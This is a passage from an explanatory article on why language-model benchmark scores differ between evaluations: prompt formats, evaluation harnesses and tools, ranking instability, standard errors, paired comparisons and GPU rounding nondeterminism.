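| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scores 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code but 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's harness. Someone who retrained LLaMA-65B perfectly and evaluated it with that harness would get 48.8%, and could wrongly conclude from the published score that the training had failed.

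The programs differed in their prompts and in how they determined the model's answer. The original prompt named the subject, HELM added "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI's harness left out the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, HELM checked which letter the model wrote, and EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text.

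Hugging Face didn't test these differences separately, but the full-answer method is the most likely cause of the gap. The original code and HELM read answers in different ways, yet their scores differed by at most 2.4 points on the five models in the table. The weakest models also did better with full answers. When scored on answer letters, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B got about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, so they had probably not learned to connect a letter with its option.

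EleutherAI's volunteers changed the harness to match the original MMLU code, and the leaderboard's maintainers began rescoring every model. A second fault affected LLaMA models in particular, because they handle whitespace tokens differently from other models. In *Score gap in arc challenge*, a user reported that two LLaMA-based models had scored 59.2% and 60.1% on the leaderboard but should have scored about 66%. The maintainers confirmed the fault and reran those models too.

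Ordinary users kept finding smaller gaps between their own scores and the leaderboard's. One got 58.60% for a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 54.89% on the leaderboard. In the discussion *gsm8k score largely different from local run*, the maintainers told the user to install the exact version of the harness they used, then closed the discussion. The user had reported running the latest code, so a change between versions could plausibly explain the gap, but nobody confirmed this.

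### The standards that followed

The format also matters for models that came after LLaMA. Biderman and colleagues scored five models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, without worked examples. They ran the test once in the cloze format and once with the options listed in the style of MMLU.

| Model | Cloze format | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
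| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Using lettered options lowered Falcon's ARC score by 14.3 points and raised Mixtral's by 24.6. Mistral led Falcon by 46.5 points with lettered options and by 9.9 without them. Biderman and colleagues believe that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used lettered options for their published ARC scores. As far as they know, the developers never stated this in their technical reports, which confused people who tried to reproduce the scores.

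Gu and colleagues found the same confusion in published ARC-Challenge scores, where Llama-2-13B had 48.8%, 49.4%, 59.4% or 67.6%, depending on the source. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the cloze format, listed Llama-2-13B at 59.4% and the newer Llama-3-8B at 60.2%, which makes them look about equally good. The Llama 3 developers, who used lettered options, reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same two models.

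Their answer was OLMES, a standard for ten multiple-choice tests that fixes each choice in advance:

- Every test has a set prompt. It puts a space before each option's letter, because many tokenizers would otherwise treat the "B" in the list and the "B" in the answer as different tokens.
- Every test has five worked examples, which the developers chose by hand so that the correct letters are balanced.
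- Most tests with more than 1,500 questions use a fixed random sample of 1,000.
- Every test has a set length correction. Gu and colleagues tried four corrections on 15 models and found that one fixed choice per test did almost as well as the best choice for each model.
- The harness runs each model in both formats and keeps the better score.

The last rule lets weak and strong models appear in one table, since weak models need the cloze format and strong ones do better when answering with an option's letter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, follows the full standard.

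In HELM, every model receives the same five examples per subject and has to write the letter of its answer, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). Every model except Anthropic's Claude also receives the same prompt. HELM's developers publish every prompt and reply, so outsiders can check how the harness parsed each reply.

No single standard dominates. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points. But re-evaluating a model with the same harness usually reproduces the original scores. The project that IBM describes reran models on HELM's tasks, and the scores mostly matched the official ones. The researchers traced the mismatches to faults in the procedure.

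### Reordering three models by changing the settings

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, May 2026) examines how far an evaluator could change a ranking with settings that other evaluators might reasonably use. It covers three open-weight models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, each tuned to follow instructions. The five benchmarks relate to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognizes implicit hate speech, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

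They varied four settings:

- the prompt: a bare question, one that tells the model to be careful and honest, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to think step by step
- the number of worked examples: none, three or five
- the randomness with which the model chose its words: none, low (a temperature of 0.3) or moderate (0.7)
- the way of reading the answer: searching the written reply, or comparing the probabilities of the possible answers

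Randomness doesn't apply when the harness compares probabilities, so each model had 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations with written replies and 4 × 3 = 12 with probabilities, or 48 per benchmark. CrowS-Pairs allows only the 12 with probabilities, so the three models and five benchmarks made 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 combinations. Each benchmark used the same 292 or 295 items in every combination. The models ran in a compressed 4-bit form that fits on a home computer's graphics card.

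Their main measure, the rank-flip rate, compares two models, A and B, on one benchmark. If A scores higher under $N_A$ of the $N$ combinations and B scores higher under $N_B$, the rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}.$$

If model A leads in 30 of 48 combinations, model B leads in 15 and they tie in 3, the rate is 15/48, or 0.31. It is 0 if the order never reverses, and it can't exceed 0.5. This table gives the highest rate among the three pairs of models, and how many of the six possible orderings of the models occurred in at least one combination.

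| Benchmark | Combinations | Highest rank-flip rate | Orderings reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.479 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | 48 | 0.438 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 0.354 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | 48 | 0.292 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 0.250 | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could put the three models in any order by choosing the settings, though one of the six orderings appears only with moderate randomness, which is not a default for these benchmarks. Qwen's TruthfulQA score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3% across settings, and changing only how the answer was read changed it by up to 46.8 points.

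The rank-flip rate ignores the size of a lead, so a reversal by half a point counts as much as one by 20 points. Two models that are about equally good will change places often, even if the settings have little effect. Some reversals may also be due to chance, because there are fewer than 300 items per benchmark. Li and colleagues checked this on a small scale by repeating four combinations on three random 80% subsets of TruthfulQA. The order of the models didn't change.

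Part of the instability also comes from mixing two different tasks, writing an answer and ranking given answers. When Li and colleagues counted only the 12 probability-based combinations on TruthfulQA, the order of the models never reversed. When they counted only the 36 written-reply combinations, the highest reversal rate was 0.361, so the prompt, examples and randomness were enough to reorder the models.

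The software that searches written replies for an answer also failed in places. On ToxiGen with the step-by-step prompt, it found a usable answer in 88% of replies on average and 48% in the worst case. All six XSTest orderings still occurred after Li and colleagues removed combinations with many unreadable replies.

An earlier version of their harness had a worse fault. It cut off the end of prompts longer than 2,048 tokens, where the question is, so prompts with many worked examples sometimes reached the model without the question. Li and colleagues found this and seven other bugs in a review, fixed them and ran all 612 combinations again. The average change was small, but one score moved by 51 points.

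They also ran Qwen through three public packages with nominally the same setup: 16-bit precision, no worked examples, no randomness and 300 items.

| Benchmark | lm-eval | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% |

The largest gap, 22.7 points, is on BBQ, between HELM and Inspect, a package from the UK AI Security Institute. The three packages' scores span 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, where lm-eval ranks the full answers and Inspect ranks the answer letters. Each package also drew its own 300 items, which may have differed, so Li and colleagues don't attribute the gaps to any one cause. The gaps still matter to anyone using another package to reproduce a score that a paper reports as "TruthfulQA, no worked examples".

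The study covers three models, and its settings were hand-picked rather than sampled from those evaluators use. The 4-bit compression seems to matter little, since the models ranked the same at 16 bits in 17 of 18 cases, though one score moved by 20.7 points. Model size matters more. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and the 34-billion-parameter Yi, the spread between four basic combinations almost vanished on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs, but on TruthfulQA and BBQ it stayed as wide or widened. Larger models may therefore be harder to reorder on some benchmarks, but two families are too few to be sure.

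### When the harness supplies the tools

Many current benchmarks test agents, meaning models that use tools, such as a file editor, to work on a task over many steps. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the model 500 real software problems and checks its fixes with automatic tests. Besides presenting each problem, the harness describes the available tools to the model, carries out its requests, returns the results, handles errors and determines when to stop. The benchmark doesn't prescribe a harness, so each developer uses its own.

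OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but the model's entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a simple shared harness, was 26%. OpenAI had not disclosed which tools it used in its evaluation. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) attempts to reproduce the published scores of the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Mavrin first read the logs behind the leaderboard entry. The larger model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. This looked like a model inventing things. Mavrin suspected instead that the model had learned to use that tool in training, and tested the idea in several steps:

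1. Mavrin showed gpt-oss-20b 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier runs, without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call.
2. Further prompts revealed what information the model passed to each tool.
3. Mavrin asked the model to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of them only rarely, so Mavrin treated a tool as real only if the model had also called it without being told that it existed.
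4. The tools that survived were a command line, apply_patch, and three others that list, search and open files. Mavrin built them into a new harness.

OpenAI trained these models on its own message format, called Harmony, but most software converts messages to and from a more common format. Mavrin's harness uses Harmony throughout. The model didn't reliably use the tools when their definitions were in the part of the prompt that OpenAI's documentation recommends, but it did after Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message at the start.

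| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

The three matches are strong evidence that the published scores were real and that the weights can reach them. They don't show whether the tools, the format or both produced the matches, since Mavrin reports no scores with either one alone. They also don't prove that OpenAI used the same tools. At high effort, Mavrin restarted runs that had run out of space for text until the model finished, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI did the same. Mavrin also attributes the larger model's 36-point gap to the harness, but scored only the smaller model.

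### One harness for many models

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that not every model needs its developer's own harness for re-evaluation. The team built one public harness at Amazon and used it to run 38 models on four coding benchmarks, five times each. They could compare their result with a published score for 66 pairs of model and benchmark. The published score lay inside their 95% interval in 44 pairs, below it in 17 and above it in 5. Both gpt-oss models matched or beat their published scores. The larger one beat its score on SWE-bench Verified, which supports Mavrin's explanation of the leaderboard gap.

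The 61 successes include 17 cases in which the harness scored higher than the developer's. Counting these is fair when the aim is to show that a harness doesn't hold a model back. But in an anchor check, a score that is too high is also a mismatch, so 44 of 66 is the better figure. Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench Pro, whose public test environments contain later versions of the code. This leak can raise scores by up to 6.9%, and it may have raised the published results more than the harness's.

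Gupta and colleagues also adapted some details of the harness to each model family, while keeping the main loop, error reports and scoring the same. They gave GPT models an apply_patch tool, which fits Mavrin's finding. Grok did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate ones. It also confused line numbers with the text of a file, so the researchers switched the numbers off. To encourage tool use, they told Claude models to aim for a certain number of tool calls. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number, so the researchers simply told these models to use tools as much as possible.

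Outside coding, the harness may hardly matter. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with five harnesses on 150 tasks. Each task was to sort 36 to 60 loose notes into a sensible hierarchy of folders, which they scored from 0 to 100. The models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. The average effect of a harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, and for seven of the nine models the best and worst harness were at most 2.3 points apart. When they repeated one combination three times with identical settings, the average score varied by 0.4 points, so most of the harness effects are hard to tell from noise.

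### Why the studies disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue almost the opposite, that on long tasks, among the best models, the harness often matters more than the model. To test this, they ran three models with three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no way to retry failed steps, the improved one added retries and shortened the text the model had to read, and the full one added checks and the ability to undo mistakes.

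| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while scores under a single harness differed by 2.5 to 5 points between models. Zhang and colleagues computed the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which averages 18.48, and the variance across models under each harness, which averages 2.37. The harness therefore accounts for 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

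They also counted how often two models changed places between two harnesses, and found 6 reversals in 9 comparisons. That is the most possible with three harnesses, because each pair of models can reverse in at most two of the three harness comparisons. But some of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point. Each score is based on 200 attempts, so half a point is a single attempt. GLM leads Kimi by half a point with the minimal harness, and Kimi leads GPT by half a point with the improved one. If the leading model had failed one more attempt in each case, both pairs would have tied and three of the six reversals would have disappeared.

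The 7.8 also depends on which models and harnesses were compared. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they had nearly equal scores on a public ranking, and included a deliberately bare harness. Ou and colleagues instead used models that ranged from small to very strong and five harnesses that all worked well for sorting files. Each result is correct for its own comparison, but neither ratio measures how much harnesses matter in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claim to long tasks and similar models.

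*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven public harnesses across ten models and 274 office and programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 with OpenCode to 25.9 with Goose. Six of the seven harnesses were best for at least one model. Each combination ran only once per task, so chance may explain part of the smaller gaps, but not the 39.2-point gap.

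These studies suggest that a model often scores within a few points across well-made harnesses, and that a large drop usually means the model can't work with that harness. Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's failures to its choice of tools and to runs that stalled after a tool error. Stronger models' scores also varied less across harnesses, which is some evidence against Zhang and colleagues' argument that better models won't make the problem go away. However, the share of tasks that a model completed perfectly still depended on the harness. It varied by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average.

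### The same settings for all, or the best for each

When models score best under different settings, an evaluator can use the same settings for all of them or look for the best settings for each. The maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard defended shared settings in the GSM8K discussion. They pointed out that developers often report scores from a setup that suits their own model, such as a special prompt, and that identical settings make scores comparable.

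But shared settings can favor one model. In the ARC-Challenge results of Biderman and colleagues, Mistral leads Falcon by 9.9 points if both use the cloze format and by 46.5 if both use lettered options. If each model uses its better format, the lead is 32.2 points. The cloze format greatly understates Mistral's ability, and lettered options put Falcon near the level of guessing. Hugging Face considered choosing the one method with the highest average score, which for MMLU would have meant comparing the letters' probabilities. It noted that restricting the model to four letters may help weak models too much.

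Searching for the best settings can bias comparisons between models. A developer that tries 50 prompts on its own model and one on a rival's will favor its own, even if all 50 are equally good, because the highest of 50 noisy scores is partly luck. OLMES limits this bias by allowing only two formats and trying both on every model. Another safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of items and report the score on another.

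Yao and colleagues tested how much evaluators gain by matching the harness to the model. They picked each model's best harness on one part of their tasks, then compared it on the remaining tasks with the single harness that was best across all models. Choosing a harness for each model changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by 2.5 to 2.7 points, so it may still be worthwhile for someone who needs finished work. The choice of shared harness also matters, because using Goose for every model would have lowered Qwen's score by 39 points.

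Zhang and colleagues accept either using one disclosed harness for all models or running every model with every harness and reporting how much each factor matters. The smallest version of the second design, with two models and two harnesses, takes twice as many runs as a single-harness comparison and shows whether the winner depends on the harness. If it does, the evaluator should report both results, because neither ranking depends on the models alone.

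The better choice depends on the purpose. A company that will run every candidate model in its own software should test them all in that software, even if it suits some of them badly. A researcher who wants to know what a set of weights can do needs settings that suit the model, including the message format and tools it was trained with. An anchor check needs the settings that produced the published score, even if other settings work better.

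## Chance variation and how large a difference must be

An evaluator can use the right weights, items, prompt and tools and still miss the published score, because chance affects an evaluation in three ways:

- A test has a limited number of items, and another equally good selection would give a somewhat different score.
- Language models usually choose their words at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.
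- Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware or on what else a server is doing.

Someone who reruns a checkpoint on its original items needs to allow only for randomness in the model's answers and for rounding, but must also allow for the choice of items when estimating how well the model handles questions of that kind.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of an unlimited supply of similar questions correctly, and a test contains $n$ of them. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer lies $1-p$ above the average and a wrong one lies $p$ below it, so the variance of a single answer is

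$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and $p$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the measured score instead. For a score of 35% on 30 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 / 30} = 0.087$, or 8.7 points. For 77% on 198 questions, it is 3.0 points.

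About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. If two models with similar scores are tested on separate sets of questions of the same size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either score.

| Score | Standard error | 95% margin on the score | Difference needed between two models with separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
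| 35% on 30 questions | 8.7 points | ±17.1 points | 24.1 points |
| 77% on 198 questions | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 80% on 1,000 questions | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 42% on 25,282 questions | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points | 0.9 points |

The formula understates the error when questions come in groups. MGSM, for example, has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 items carry less information than 2,500 separate problems would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction that economists and other social scientists use:

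$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}.$$

$D_g$ is the sum, over the questions in group $g$, of the model's score on each question minus its overall score. If the model tends to get a group's questions all right or all wrong, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. In Miller's tests on Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

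The 1.96 rule also relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that confidence intervals based on it usually understate the uncertainty badly on small tests, and advise against them below a few hundred items. In an extreme case, if a model solves 0 of 30 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that solves 9.5% of such problems would fail all 30 about one time in twenty.

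### Random answers

Part of the variance $p(1-p)$ comes from differences between questions and part from the model's inconsistency on each one. If $x_i$ is the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly and the evaluator asks every question $K$ times, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)}.$$

Asking each question more than once shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second, with one answer per question, is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

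Many evaluators instead set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against this as a way to reduce noise. On a true/false test where the model answers immediately, a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at normal temperature becomes 100% at temperature zero, and a 40% chance becomes zero. Each question's score stops varying between runs, but scores differ more from question to question. If the original chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

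The total variance with one answer per question at normal temperature is also 1/4. Temperature zero therefore doesn't make an estimate of general ability more precise, and it removes the benefit of asking each question repeatedly. Similarly, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that total noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, was about equal at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8. Only the split between noise from the choice of questions and noise from the sampling of answers changed.

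Temperature zero can also change the score. If the chances of a correct answer on the true/false test were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score would be 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. Temperature zero makes reruns on the same items agree more closely, but this helps in an anchor check only if the published score also used temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept that setting.

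### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

With fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no random choices, a model should always write the same text. It often doesn't, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does a very large number of these additions for each token.

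Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of additions changes between requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the rounding for the same prompt can change from one minute to the next.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were identical.

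Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the variation to the unpredictable timing of a GPU's parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because the calculations a language model uses to write text don't depend on which thread finishes first. The lab's explanation fits its experiment better, since a fix for batch size alone removed all the variation.

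Rounding matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another setup it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so its output differed from that point on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the same pattern on several kinds of GPU, where rounding barely changed probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

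A different word early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different final answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. This table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy across the twelve:

| Model | Test | 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME 2024, 30 problems | 9.2 points | 0 |
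| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500, 500 problems | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no long reasoning) | AIME 2024, 30 problems | 1.7 points | 0 |

Using 32-bit numbers almost eliminates the variation but doubles the memory and the running time. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation. Another solution is software that makes the order of addition independent of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, this increased the running time of a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such software to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Evaluators who use a hosted copy don't have these options, since hosts currently don't guarantee identical outputs, according to *GYROval*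 (2026).

Rerunning a model on a large test changes its score very little. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same command. Between the runs, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. With an older type of GPU, 2.7% changed. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points in either case, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

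If a share $f$ of the outcomes on $n$ questions changes at random, the score moves by about $\sqrt{f/n}$. With $f$ = 2.7%, that is 0.1 percentage points on 25,282 questions and 3 points on 30. Reasoning models' scores can vary more than this because rounding has more chances to change a long answer.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Most of the noise from the choice of items cancels out when two models answer the same questions. Suppose that models A and B both take a test of 1,000 questions:

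| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 750 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 150 |

A scores 81% and B scores 79%. For each question, subtract B's result from A's. The difference is 1 on the 60 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 40 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 900. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreements, the average difference is $(b-c)/n = 0.02$ and its standard error is

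$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 - 0.0004}{1000}} \approx 0.010.$$

The 2-point lead is about 2 standard errors. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 examples each, at about 80% accuracy, the standard error would be $\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or 1.8 points, and the lead would be only about 1.1 standard errors.

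Pairing helps more when the models agree more often. If their successes were unrelated, two models with 80% accuracy would disagree on about 320 of the 1,000 questions, and pairing would not help. Here they disagree on only 100. Even so, a difference of 2 standard errors is borderline. The exact coin-toss calculation, which the LeWorldModel reproduction also used, gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least as lopsided as 60 to 40.

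Kübler and colleagues used the same idea to check whether running a model with fewer computing resources makes it worse. When they switched part of Llama-3.1-8B's calculations to 8-bit numbers, accuracy fell by 0.79 points. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the drop is 1.8 standard errors and might be chance. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than 4 standard errors and almost certainly real. Another 8-bit version changed 8.7% of individual outcomes, compared with 9.0% for the first, but its accuracy was within 0.04 points of the original model's. Counting changed outcomes is therefore a poor test of whether a model has become worse.

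They also say their method can detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. That drop, in a larger Llama model, had a p-value of 0.025 in their main test, and they tested 17 variants this way. One p-value that low among 17 would not be surprising even if no variant were worse. The evidence is much stronger for a drop of 0.61 points in another version of the same model, which had a p-value of about 0.00001.

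A paired comparison requires the result on every item, which many papers don't publish. As a rule of thumb, Wang suggests that readers who have only the averages use the standard error of one model's score, which was about the same as the paired standard error across many pairs of models on right-or-wrong tests. In the example above, this gives 1.3 points, which is closer to the exact 1.0 than 1.8 is.

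Averaging many answers per problem lets a paired test detect smaller differences. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 12 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing alone reduces this to about 8 points. Averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4, because similar models tend to fail the same problems and most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in their answers, which averaging reduces.

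Miller's formula for planning a paired test gives the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right).$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. $\omega^2$ is the variance of the gap between the models from question to question, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances due to randomness in each model's answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions. If each model gives one random answer per question, with a variance of 1/6, it takes about 3,900 questions.

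### "A Sober Look" at reasoning models

In early 2025, many groups released small reasoning models and reported large gains on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Some groups trained their models by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models. Their evaluations differed in software, temperature and number of runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues reran the released checkpoints with one procedure in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

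In an experiment on nine models, a single model's score could differ by 5 to 15 points between runs when answers were generated with 20 random seeds, and the spread was widest on the smallest tests. Changing the temperature moved the average score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, moved it by up to 8.

The main comparison used the same type of rented GPU and the same software for every model, with each model's own best settings and ten seeds per competition test. Open-RS3 had a reported score of 46.7% on AIME 2024 but averaged 29.7% in the re-evaluation, only one point above the model its developers had started from.

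Random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain the fall from 46.7% to 29.7% by itself. Both evaluations used the same 30 problems, so the relevant figure is the variation between runs, which was 4.6 points. The fall is 3.7 times as large. The standard error for 29.7% on 30 problems is 8.3 points, which would make the fall only about 2 standard errors, but it includes variation from the choice of problems. Different settings, hardware or scoring probably contributed, though the re-evaluation doesn't show which.

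The table gives the average and standard deviation over ten runs for the starting model and four models that other groups trained from it by reinforcement learning. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, give each trained model's lead over the starting model divided by the standard error of that lead.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Lead in 2024, in standard errors | Lead in 2025, in standard errors |
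|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (R1-Distill-1.5B) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – | – |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of these methods bring little or no improvement, because the gains lie within the range of the starting model's own runs. Comparing against that range is appropriate for a score from a single run but too strict for an average of ten. STILL-3 and FastCuRL had higher averages than the starting model on the 2024 problems. STILL-3's lead nearly vanished on the 2025 problems, which supports the researchers' suspicion that some models had overfitted to the older test. They recognize DeepScaleR as the exception, with clear gains in both years.

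Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not yet learned to reason, though usually by less than ordinary instruction training did. Supervised fine-tuning raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3% to 53.0% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 41.0% on AIME 2025, gains too large for any plausible amount of noise to explain. These results therefore don't show that training reasoning models is futile.

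They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. Average scores on AIME 2024 differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this difference probably comes from randomness in the models' answers. Most of their AIME averages cover ten runs, and the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points by chance.

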